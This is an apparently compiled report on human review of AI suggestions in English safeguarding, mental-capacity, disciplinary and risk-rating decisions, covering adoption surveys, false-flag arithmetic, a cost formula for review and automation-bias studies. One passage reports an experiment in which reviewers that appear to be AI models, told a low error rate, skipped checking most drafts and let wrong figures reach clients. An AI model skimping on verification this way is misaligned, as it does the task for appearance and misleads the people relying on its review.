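# Human review of AI suggestions in safeguarding, mental-capacity, disciplinary and risk-rating decisions

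## The four kinds of decision and how AI enters them

Care services, employers, schools, police forces and probation services make decisions that can protect people, restrict their freedom or end their careers. Staff increasingly make these decisions with output from artificial intelligence (AI), such as an interview summary, a warning on a case file or a score. Human review means that a member of staff checks this output before it affects anyone. This report covers human review in four kinds of decision: whether to refer someone as at risk, whether a person can decide for themselves, whether to discipline someone, and how dangerous or vulnerable to rate someone.

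Most of the terms come from English law and practice, though other countries make the same decisions under other names. "AI suggestion" means any AI output that is relevant to the decision, including output that nobody designed as advice, such as meeting notes.

### The four decisions

A safeguarding referral is a report to the responsible authority that a child or adult may be suffering, or at risk of, abuse or neglect. For example, a home-care worker sees fresh bruises on a client's arms and tells the council. Anyone may raise such a concern, and the council then decides what to do. In England, its duties towards adults come from sections 42 to 46 of the Care Act 2014. According to the government's practice guidance, *Revisiting safeguarding practice* (2022), these duties cover an adult who has needs for care and support, is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect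 themselves because of those needs. When an adult meets these conditions, the council must make enquiries, or get another body to make them, to establish whether anyone should act. Social workers carry out or oversee the enquiries, and the police lead on any crime. Councils appear to vary widely in how many enquiries follow from the concerns they receive, according to the same guidance.

Agencies in England now share information about children earlier than they used to. Since 30 September 2026, schools, councils, NHS bodies, police, probation services and others have had a legal duty to share information relevant to a child's welfare with one another, unless sharing would harm the child more than not sharing. Mondaq's *What Education Providers Need To Know About The New Safeguarding Information Sharing* (2026) explains that they do not need parental consent or have to wait until the child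 is at risk of significant harm. Information that means little in one agency's file may matter when combined with another's. The duty does not cover referrals, but it adds more weak and early signals to the records that lead to them.

Mental capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision when it needs to be made. For example, a social worker judges whether a man with dementia can choose for himself to go home from hospital instead of into a care home. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs these assessments in England and Wales. The assessor is usually the person who needs the answer in order to act, such as a social worker, nurse, doctor or care worker. If the man has capacity, he may go home even if everyone around him thinks it unwise. If he lacks it, others decide for him in what they judge to be his best interests, and this can lead to care arrangements that deprive him of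 his liberty.

A disciplinary decision is a finding of misconduct, or a sanction for it, by an employer, platform, school or university. For example, a care-home manager dismisses a night worker for sleeping on shift. The decision-maker may be a line manager, a head teacher, a university panel or the staff of a delivery app. Sanctions range from a written warning to dismissal, exclusion from school or a closed account, and the finding can come up when the person next applies for a job.

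A risk rating is a score or band, such as low, medium or high, that determines how much protection, supervision or restriction a person receives. For example, a man recently released from prison must report more often after his probation officer raises his rating from medium to high. Police officers rate victims of domestic abuse as well as suspects, and care staff rate the chance that a resident will fall. Raising a rating therefore adds restrictions for some people and protection for others, and lowering it removes them.

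### From transcript to recommendation

AI's part in a decision can range from only writing down what people said to proposing what to do. A single home visit can produce the whole range.

Some social workers already use AI on home visits. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises two studies commissioned in 2025 by Social Work England, the profession's regulator. Respondents said some employers forbade AI in face-to-face meetings, while others promoted it on home visits. The most common tools were virtual assistants, transcription software, chatbots and programs that draft case records.

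Suppose a social worker visits Mrs Allen, an invented 82-year-old client, to review her home care, and a tablet records the conversation with her agreement. Mrs Allen mentions that her son sees to the money now. She gave him her bank card after she got in a muddle at the cash machine in the spring. She also says that the Tuesday carer doesn't always come, and that she hasn't been eating much but never does in hot weather. The table shows what software might produce from this conversation.

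| AI suggestion | What the tool might produce | What the tool has done |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Mrs Allen's words about the card, the carer and the heat, typed out in full | Turned speech into text |
| Summary | "Son manages finances. Carer visits missed. Poor appetite." | Chosen what to keep; the hot weather has gone, and so has "not always" |
| Inference | "Mrs Allen appears confused about money." | Concluded something that she did not say |
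| Flag or score | "Possible financial abuse: amber" | Sorted her into a category that calls for attention |
| Recommendation | "Refer to safeguarding. Assess capacity to manage finances. Raise risk from low to medium. Report carer to agency." | Proposed what the social worker should do |

The last row involves all four kinds of decision, and it comes from a few minutes of ordinary conversation. The son may be stealing from his mother or helping her at her request. The recording is consistent with both, and nobody has asked a follow-up question yet.

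An inference here is something the AI concludes about a person, as opposed to what the person said or what somebody observed. These are hard to tell apart in a summary because they all appear as fluent sentences in the same note. "Appears confused about money" could sit on the line below "carer visits missed" with nothing to show that only the first is an inference. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), from the Social Care Institute for Excellence, an English improvement body, draws on four discussions with technology suppliers, two with sector partners and a session with 54 people from councils and adult social care. Contributors worried that a reader of the notes could not tell the person's own words from the AI's inferences, or either of these from the practitioner's conclusions. Councils asked for help in telling transcription from inference or decision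 support. Lacey describes the result as an intelligence briefing rather than formal research, so it shows what people are currently worried about but not how often readers confuse these kinds of statement.

Official lists of AI uses tend to mix the levels. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports that the English government's guidance of November 2026 covers transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support. Identifying a gap in someone's support means concluding that they need something, which is at least an inference. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a chapter in the London borough's procedures manual, likewise lists voice-to-text software alongside data analysis that helps to identify risks early.

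Some AI suggestions do not begin with a conversation. *Using AI in adult social care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) describes sensors that produce flags. Some track heart rate, breathing and body temperature and alert carers to a deterioration, while others detect changes in a person's gait that may point to frailty. It also describes a tool for people who cannot say that they are in pain. The software identifies facial muscle movements that indicate pain, the carer works through a guided list of behaviours such as movement and vocal sounds, and the tool calculates an overall score. Because the score rests partly on the carer's own observations, a carer who later reviews it is partly checking their own work. In children's services, according to CELCIS's *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care*, an algorithm might help to prioritise referrals, again through a flag or a score.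 Care plans drafted by generative AI, which writes new text, go further than flags or scores because they propose what to do.

The scale measures how far a suggestion reaches into a decision, meaning how much of the reviewer's own work the tool has already done. This is separate from how likely the suggestion is to be wrong. A recommendation may be sound, while a misheard word in Mrs Allen's transcript can pass into the summary, then into the inference drawn from the summary, and become the reason for an amber flag.

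### Signing off, reviewing and deciding

In routine sign-off, the social worker reads the draft, corrects a name or a date, perhaps deletes a sentence that looks odd, and approves it. This is enough for a letter confirming an appointment. In heightened review, the reviewer also does at least one of three things: returns to the source material, forms a judgement independently of the AI suggestion, or brings in a second reviewer. In Mrs Allen's case, the reviewer might play back the passage about the bank card, and might also write down a view of the risk before opening the tool's score.

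Deciding also differs from approving in whose judgement the outcome expresses. A social worker who decides about Mrs Allen asks her what she spends and whether she can see her bank statements, speaks to the son, and draws a conclusion from their answers. The amber flag is one item among several, and the social worker could explain the conclusion without mentioning it. A social worker who approves opens a draft referral, finds nothing plainly wrong with it and presses "submit". In both cases, the same name goes in the same box on the form. Even heightened review does not guarantee that anyone decides, because a second reviewer who reads only the first reviewer's summary may just approve it again.

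Common definitions of human oversight do not separate a person who decides from a person who approves. The CELCIS glossary defines it as ensuring that trained professionals, not AI, make final decisions, and says that AI must never replace social workers' judgement. The second half requires a person who decides, but an organisation could claim to meet the first half with a person who approves. The Department of Health and Social Care tells care organisations that a member of staff must review any care plan made with AI to make sure it is accurate. Either a careful reading of the plan or a fresh conversation with the person it is for might meet that requirement. Lacey found wide support for keeping a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for such arrangements, but also questions about what meaningful review, challenge and accountability look like in a busy office.

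Guidance for English schools comes closer to separating what AI may draft from what a person must decide. Schools Week's *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans* reports that staff may use AI to draft initial support plans for pupils with special educational needs and disabilities (SEND), but should not leave it to AI to decide whether a pupil has a special educational need. The guidance also warns against using AI to write contributions to an education, health and care plan, a statutory document, without "a significant professional review". This leaves room for AI to draft a contribution if a person checks it seriously before approving it.

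An override is a decision that departs from the AI suggestion. Reviewers can override under either arrangement, but they need some reason to do so. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, can make such reasons harder to notice.

### How widely organisations use AI

The fullest recent figures cover children's services in England. The Local Government Association, the national membership body for councils, surveyed heads of data or digital between 13 November and 14 December 2025 for *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026). Of 151 authorities, 110 (73%) replied, and the Association weighted the answers by region and type of council. It found that 79% of children's services teams were using AI, while 4% of authorities had an AI strategy specific to those services.

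Those two numbers make the contrast look a little starker than it is. A further question showed that 74% of authorities already had guidance for staff on using AI. It also showed that 38% had a strategy for the whole authority, 46% were writing one, and 7% had none. On corporate devices, 35% permitted AI tools, 39% allowed them only where the service had a clear need, and 1% banned them.

The 79% comes from a question about AI in "any work, tasks or processes", so a council whose managers polish emails with Microsoft Copilot counts the same as one that uses AI to record home visits. Of the authorities that used AI, 95% used Copilot, which comes with standard Microsoft products, and 53% had Magic Notes, a tool for social workers that councils must buy separately. The Magic Notes figure is a better guide to AI in casework, and is equivalent to roughly two in five of all the authorities that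 replied. The councils that did not reply were more often in London, and 32% of them were rated "requires improvement" by the inspectorate Ofsted, against 15% of those that did. It is not known whether they use AI more or less than the rest.

For adult care, the figures are older and the samples smaller. The County Councils Network's *County Spotlight shines a light on how councils are embracing technology* reports that 85% of responding county and unitary councils said they had been using AI. Of the councils that had rolled it out, 70% used it in adult social care and 54% in children's services, or about 60% and 46% of all respondents. UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI* reports that the survey was based on 37 authorities and took place in early 2025. The MJ, a local-government magazine, reports on a survey in which more than two in five councils used AI in adult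 health and social care and three in ten used it in children's services. The surveys covered different councils at different times, so the gap between 30% and 79% for children's services is poor evidence of how fast use has grown.

AI take-up looks slower outside the councils. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, many adult social care providers, the companies and charities that run care homes and home care, have not yet introduced any AI. Cost is one obstacle. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* says customised tools are too expensive for many providers.

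For employers, the nearest figure again comes from councils. The MJ reports that more than four in five used AI to support a group of back-office departments that included human resources, finance, procurement and cyber security. The figure does not show how many councils, if any, used AI in a disciplinary case.

Some staff use AI without their employer's direction. Social Work England reports that, of 155 social workers who answered a survey in spring 2025, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without it. The sample is small, but the result fits Lacey's finding of informal or "shadow" use in adult care. When staff use a public chatbot on their own initiative, a manager who signs the resulting assessment may not know that it contains an AI suggestion to review.

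Much of AI's appeal is that it saves time. In a pilot in adult social care at Swindon Borough Council, the time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5 hours and the average assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, according to government figures reported by News Anyway. Social workers are less hopeful about AI that informs decisions. In the Social Work England research, 83% of respondents saw potential for AI to reduce administrative burden, while 48% were optimistic about its capacity to aid decisions and 46% about its capacity to identify risk and need.

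Present use seems to follow the same order. In its May 2026 response to a government call for evidence, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said that most applications in children's social care are low-risk tasks such as summarising case records, transcribing meetings and searching existing data in plain language. "Low-risk" is techUK's own description, and its members sell these tools. When the government opened the call in March, it said in the Department for Education's *AI & technology in children’s social care* (2026) that it had "limited information" on how councils were using AI in practice, so it had little with which to check techUK's claim.

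## Why these decisions need stronger review than routine work

When a council sends an appointment letter with the wrong date, the client usually rings within days and the council sends a new one. Little harm follows, so routine sign-off is enough. Decisions about safeguarding, mental capacity, discipline and risk differ from the letter in seven ways, although not all seven apply equally to each type of decision.

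### Seven differences from routine work

A mistake in either direction can do severe harm. A missed safeguarding referral can leave a child with someone who beats him, and a needless one can put an innocent family under investigation. Many fields deal with uncertainty by erring on the side of safety. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, point out that this is harder in child welfare, where intervening and not intervening both carry risks. The other decisions also carry risks either way. If an assessor wrongly finds that a man lacks capacity, he may lose his home, and if she wrongly finds that he has it, he may return to a flat where he cannot feed himself. A care home may dismiss an innocent worker or keep a violent one on the night shift. A risk rating that is too high restricts someone needlessly, and one that is too low may leave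 a victim unprotected.

Some of these harms are hard to undo. An adoption order ends the birth parents' legal relationship with their child, and family courts in England and Wales made 3,835 of them in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly*. Few referrals lead to adoption, and a judge decides the cases that get that far, but the record often begins with a referral. A care-home resident could go home, unless her family has given up the tenancy. A worker who wins an appeal may get his job back but still have a damaged reputation. Risk ratings are the easiest to correct because an officer can change one the next day, but an assault can happen before then. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that a score can make an uncertain future look more settled than it is, and that this matters most when a choice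 is hard to reverse. Ji writes mainly about people choosing their own path in life, but an official choosing for someone else could make the same mistake.

The decision-maker often has coercive power over the person they are deciding about. In the year to March 2025, councils in England received 364,900 applications to authorise care that may deprive adults of their liberty in care homes and hospitals, and granted 97.5% of those they fully assessed (Department of Health and Social Care, *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025*, 2026). Later figures may not be comparable, because a Supreme Court judgment of 2 June 2026 changed the definition of deprivation of liberty across the UK (Department of Health and Social Care, *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty*, 2026). A probation rating can determine how often someone must report. Employers and schools cannot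 detain anyone, but they can take away a wage or a school place. A safeguarding referral does not compel anyone by itself, but it may bring in an agency that has the power to. Coercion is least relevant when a rating determines how much protection someone gets, as when a domestic-abuse victim loses help because their rating falls.

The person affected may also find it hard to object. Someone whose capacity is in doubt may not follow the reasoning well enough to dispute it, and the system gives most attention to those who protest. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) says it is "distinctly unlikely" that anyone will scrutinise the situation of a person who is not actively objecting to being deprived of liberty. Others do not know that they can object. *People waiting too long for mental health care* (2026), by England's health and care regulator, the Care Quality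 Commission, quotes a former patient, Emily, who did not know her rights when a hospital detained her. Families may not know that there is anything to dispute. In the Colorado county studied in Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), families that child protection decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. A man on probation may hesitate to challenge his risk rating in case he seems uncooperative. Employees can usually object more easily because they can read the allegation and bring a union representative, but a delivery rider may find only that he can no longer log in to the app.

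Many of these decisions have no agreed right answer. Nordmo and colleagues describe a 2018 Spanish study in which child-protection professionals read the same case, and 62% recommended keeping the family together while 38% recommended separating them. Both groups used similar kinds of argument but gave them different weight. Capacity assessors can likewise disagree about whether a man has really weighed up the risks of going home or has only repeated them. In a disciplinary case, people can agree that the night worker was asleep and still disagree about whether sleeping on shift deserves dismissal. With risk ratings, it may later become clear whether a man reoffends, but the boundary between "medium" and "high" is a matter of policy. A reviewer therefore can't check an AI suggestion against a record such as a diary, and has to examine the evidence and the reasoning.

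Feedback on these decisions comes late or never. Grimon and Mills calculated from California records for 2014 to 2019 that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Those mistakes came to light only because the children came to the agency's notice again. If a man moves into a care home because an assessor thought he lacked capacity, nobody finds out how he would have managed at home. If a man rated high risk commits no offence under close supervision, it can be unclear whether the supervision worked or he was never dangerous. An employer may learn from a tribunal that a dismissal was unfair, but only if the worker brings a claim. The same wrong AI suggestion can therefore recur for years without anyone noticing.

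The most important evidence may not be in the record. The Colorado tool calculated its score from several hundred items, mostly about a family's past contact with child protection, and did not include the current allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore receive a low score, even though state law required workers to investigate. An opinion piece in The MJ makes the related point that social workers notice tone, inflection and context, which data leave out. Mrs Allen's expression when her son comes into the room would not appear in her transcript. A man's capacity may become clear only when someone explains the choice in simpler words, and a disciplinary file may omit a colleague nobody has interviewed. A probation officer may know that a man lost his job yesterday, before anyone has entered it in the system.

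### How often a flag is right when serious cases are rare

Suppose a council receives 1,000 safeguarding referrals, of which 50 are serious. Its software flags 80% of the serious referrals and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These numbers are hypothetical.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

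Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are right. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the tool as nearly 90% accurate, because it sorts 895 of the 1,000 referrals correctly. A tool that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

The false flags outnumber the true ones because far more referrals are harmless than serious. If 200 of the 1,000 referrals were serious, the same software would produce 160 true flags and 80 false ones, so two flags in three would be right. A tool that works well in a specialist team may therefore produce mostly false alarms at the council's first point of contact.

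Real tools can have a different mix of errors. What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, developed models with four local authorities to predict eight outcomes. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021) describes how the models took a case at the point where a social worker would decide whether to intervene, and predicted whether it would escalate later. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding text from social workers' reports did not reliably help.

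With those error rates and the same 50 serious referrals, the council would get 10 true flags, 15 false ones and 40 misses. A larger share of the flags would be right than in the first example, but a reviewer who opened only flagged files would never see most of the serious cases. The models predate today's generative AI and are poor evidence of what current tools can do, but they show that checking only flagged files may leave most of a tool's errors uncorrected.

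### When extra review pays

Extra review costs time, and reviewers sometimes replace a correct suggestion with a wrong decision. It is worth doing when

p·d·H > C + (1 − p)·f·G

On the left, p is the chance that the AI suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that the review corrects it, and H is the harm that the correction avoids. On the right, C is the burden of the review, including delay. The last term is the damage that review can do, where f is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct suggestion and G is the resulting harm.

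Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong, review corrects half of those, and a mistake in either direction does 100 units of harm. Review then prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units of harm per case. If the reviewer also overturns 2% of correct suggestions, that adds 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 units of harm, leaving a net gain of 0.6 before the cost of review. If the reviewer overturns only 1%, the gain rises to 1.55. At 3%, review does more harm than good even if it costs nothing.

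Severe harm alone therefore doesn't justify more review, because it usually makes both H and G large. The review also has to distinguish wrong suggestions from right ones. When 5% of suggestions are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong suggestion as a right one for the review to prevent more harm than it causes. A second signature from someone who has seen only the same summary adds work but does little to improve that ratio. Returning to the recording, or asking Mrs Allen what she spends, can improve it because the reviewer learns something the tool did not take into account.

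The seven differences affect different parts of the calculation. Correcting the appointment letter before posting prevents little harm, because the client would soon have rung about the mistake anyway. If the person affected cannot object and the harm is hard to undo, the reviewer may be the last one able to correct the mistake, so H is higher. Evidence outside the record gives a careful reviewer a better chance of finding the error. Without feedback, however, an organisation may not know p, d or f. *READY or Not* (2026), on how to deploy AI agents reliably, proposes that organisations either measure their reviewers' success rate or state openly what rate they are assuming.

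Whether reviewers should reopen unflagged files depends largely on how the council weighs a missed child against a needless investigation. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a reviewer needs little skill to improve on the flags in the illustrative council, because most of them are wrong. Only 10 of the 865 unflagged files are wrong, so to improve on those results a reviewer would have to be about 86 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. If missing a serious case is ten times as harmful as investigating a harmless one, the required ratio falls to about 9 for unflagged files. It rises to about 4 for flagged files, because dismissing a true flag now does much more harm.

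*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two systems for catching errors in American food-assistance payments. In the first, staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged. In the second, unflagged cases could also receive ordinary review. When the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error fell from 80% to 60%, the first system met its target in 17 jurisdictions and the second in 25. When the AI stayed at 80% but the staff's chance of correcting a real flagged error fell to 60%, the figures were 17 and 24. Weaker reviewers therefore did about as much damage as a weaker AI. Reviewers may find it harder to reach such success rates in safeguarding, where right answers are less clear than in payment cases.

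Underestimating how often the AI is wrong can also lead reviewers to check too little. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers who were told that the error rate was 3%, when it was really 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up. The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment counted each error as 600 minutes lost, which averages 135 minutes per draft. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the experiment illustrates the risk of misplaced trust but does not establish how people would behave.

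### Human judgement may be the weaker part

Organisations often answer worries about an algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects examples from policymakers, courts and suppliers. In one, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stress that supervisors have full discretion over the suggestions of their child-protection screening tool. Discretion protects families only if the people who exercise it judge well, and there is good evidence that they often judge inconsistently.

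Nordmo and colleagues asked 49 Norwegian child-welfare workers to rate the care in ten invented cases from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Their agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, and for some cases the ratings were hard to distinguish from random choices. About a quarter of the variation arose because some workers were consistently stricter than others, so a family's result would depend partly on which worker assessed it. Six months later, 44 workers rated specific concerns, such as alcohol misuse or violence, in the same cases. Agreement rose only to 0.54, an increase that could have been due to chance. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Illinois Structured Decision Support Protocol* (Kang and Poertner, 2006) found that, even with a structured procedure, 41 workers agreed little about how far to intervene in three cases.

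Child-welfare workers' predictions look no better. Nordmo and colleagues summarise a series of British studies in which the workers' forecasts were, on average, close to chance, and they tended to expect more bad outcomes than occurred. All these studies used written cases. Nordmo and colleagues note that teams in Norway make the major decisions after going through the whole file. The results may therefore apply more to a lone reviewer at a screen than to a case conference.

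Delay can also harm people. The English deprivation-of-liberty applications took an average of 126 days to complete, and councils completed only 21.1% of standard applications within the legal limit of 21 days. They closed about half of all completed applications without any assessment. In Wales, councils met the deadline for 37% of standard assessments in the year to March 2026, according to Nation.Cymru's *Care delays left people unlawfully deprived of their liberty in Wales*. Welsh inspectors said delays left many people "unlawfully deprived of their liberty, without legal safeguards or recourse". If each assessor spent an extra hour rechecking one person's file, somebody else would wait longer for a first assessment, and C in the calculation includes what happens to that second person.

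The third objection is that a well-tested tool may do better than the people who are supposed to correct it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines the review of default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who did not respond to a claim. In that study, unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI tool on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers who had the tool's help caught most of its mistakes and, on most requirements, did better than the tool alone.

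Such results are not typical. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

The evidence from child protection is more encouraging, and comes from real cases. Grimon and Mills ran a trial with 4,681 children in the Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. For randomly chosen households, the team deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child would enter foster care within two years. Children in those households later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six hospital measures improved by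 0.05 standard deviations, which only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance, but it belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's developer.

The trial supports giving social workers a tool but gives little reason to replace them with it. The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that they talked more about who had custody and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills estimated that if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, the children would have done no better than they did with the teams, even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small difference either way.

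These objections show that a human check does not make every decision safer. They are also reasons not to use one professional's unaided opinion as the standard for AI suggestions, and not to add a second review to every file while people are still waiting for a first. An organisation with a tested tool should be able to say what information its reviewers have that the tool lacks.

They do not undermine the case for stronger review where the reviewer can answer that question. In Colorado, the teams of about five had heard the current allegation and knew that the score left it out. The tool's developers had also tested it on a defined outcome, so its score is very different from a general-purpose assistant's inference that Mrs Allen "appears confused about money". Inconsistent judgement is partly a reason to organise review differently, for instance by combining independent opinions.

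Reviewers who take a fresh look at the person can also find information missing from the file. The Care Quality Commission's *A way out* reports on 88 independent reviews of people with a learning disability or autism who were in long-term segregation in hospitals in England. An independent chair led each review and spoke to the person's family, advocates and care team. The reviews found that some providers knew little about the person's past or needs. Of the 88 people, 35 have since left segregation. Some might have left without a review, and there was no comparison group to test this.

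Better prediction also cannot settle a decision that is partly about values. The Colorado score estimated whether a child would enter foster care, but the team had to decide whether a visit would help. An accurate forecast that a man will fall if he goes home does not show that he lacks the capacity to take that risk.

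## How automation bias changes a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who goes back to the recording can still miss an error if the AI suggestion has already shaped what she expects to hear. Researchers described this effect, called automation bias, first in aviation and later in medicine, where most of the measurements still come from. On automation bias, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a mammography experiment, a study of national-security decisions and several general reviews.

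### From the suggestion to the decision

Suppose Mrs Allen's social worker opens the amber flag, "possible financial abuse", before she plays back any of the recording. The flag then acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. Researchers measure the pull of an anchor with the weight of advice, w:

w = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

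If the social worker would have rated the risk at 30 out of 100 on her own, the tool's score is 70, and she settles on 50, then the weight w is (50 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its score.

Moving about halfway towards advice is sensible if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, according to earlier work cited by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) in *Stuck on Suggestions*. People usually move only about 30% of the way. In the paper's own experiment, pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure 0.55. A good reviewer would move only towards good advice. The AI's estimate influenced these experts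 less when it was poor, but it still had some effect.

The flag also affects where the social worker directs her attention. Because it is about money, she replays the passage about the bank card and skips the one about the carer who doesn't always come. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on automation to how people allocate limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises their analysis as showing that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about.

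Once the social worker has found something that fits the flag, she may stop looking. *Black Box Warning*, an article about chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to think hard about the evidence they have. Mrs Allen said that her son has her card, which fits the flag. The social worker therefore doesn't ask whether he brings back receipts, although the answer might clear him.

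She may also feel that the judgement is no longer entirely hers. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes automation bias as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the psychologist to the system. Accepting the flag can also feel safer, because if she dismisses it and the money disappears, the file will show that she overruled a warning.

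The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anchoring can be measured directly, but most experiments record only what people concluded, not what they looked at or how responsible they felt. The sequence is therefore only a plausible explanation of the results, and a reviewer may skip some steps.

### Four biases and two kinds of error

The term "automation bias" overlaps with three others, and writers do not always distinguish them in the same way. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, treat anchoring on AI advice as one form of automation bias.

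| Term | What the reviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Gives the AI suggestion too much weight and discounts what contradicts it | Refers the son because of the amber flag, despite bank statements that show nothing unusual |
| Automation complacency | Stops checking a tool that has usually been right | Has seen forty accurate summaries and no longer plays back the recordings |
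| Anchoring | Starts from the first figure or opinion and adjusts too little | Would have rated the risk low, sees "high" and settles on medium |
| Confirmation bias | Gives too much weight to evidence for a view already held | Already distrusts the son and hears the bank-card remark as proof |

Confirmation bias also occurs without AI, but an AI flag can give the reviewer the view that she then tries to confirm. Complacency depends on the tool's past performance. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. If a supplier makes a tool more accurate, reviewers may therefore check it less, and a larger share of its remaining errors may get through.

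Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues. An error of commission occurs when someone inappropriately follows an automated suggestion. For example, a care-planning tool recommends ordinary meals for a resident, and a care worker serves them although she saw him choke on toast the day before. An error of omission occurs when someone fails to notice a problem because the system did not detect it. For example, a resident slides slowly out of bed without setting off the fall sensor, and a night worker doesn't look in because the sensor is silent.

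Errors of omission may be harder to prevent because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. The equivalent in safeguarding is a referral that the AI has not flagged.

### Counting abandoned judgements

To measure automation bias, researchers ask people to judge a case alone, show them advice that is sometimes wrong, and ask them to judge the case again. They then count how often someone gives up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure in a 2012 systematic review of automation bias in health care, and called each such change a negative consultation. Counting how often people agree with an AI is not enough, because they may agree with it when it is right.

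The review, which covered older systems for tasks such as interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs), is now mainly of historical interest. Rosbach and colleagues report that the rate of negative consultations in various medical disciplines was between 6% and 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from such systems made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

A low rate of automation bias can be misleading, because the rate depends on which decisions the researchers count. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each, 736 decisions in total. Each doctor answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. In 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor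 gave up the right answer. Those 17 are about 2% of all decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the doctor needed to resist the model's answer.

The lower figure measures how much harm occurred with that tool on those questions, and would fall if the tool were wrong less often. The higher figure measures how well reviewers kept to their correct judgements when the tool was wrong. Even if a supplier would rather advertise the lower figure, an organisation that relies on its reviewers as a safeguard needs the higher one.

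Some experiments instead compare two groups, one given sound advice and the other faulty advice. This is closer to ordinary work, where a reviewer often opens the draft before forming a view, but it can't show which individuals gave up a correct judgement. Both methods are better at detecting errors of commission than errors of omission.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 participants, nearly all qualified pathologists, each judged 20 images without help and judged the same images with AI at least two weeks later. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a correct AI estimate moved the expert to the right side of the threshold.

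The AI still helped on average, with the mean error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. A hospital that looked only at this average would have missed that the AI had moved more experts to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side. No group judged the images twice without AI, so it is possible that some of the 38 would have changed their minds anyway.

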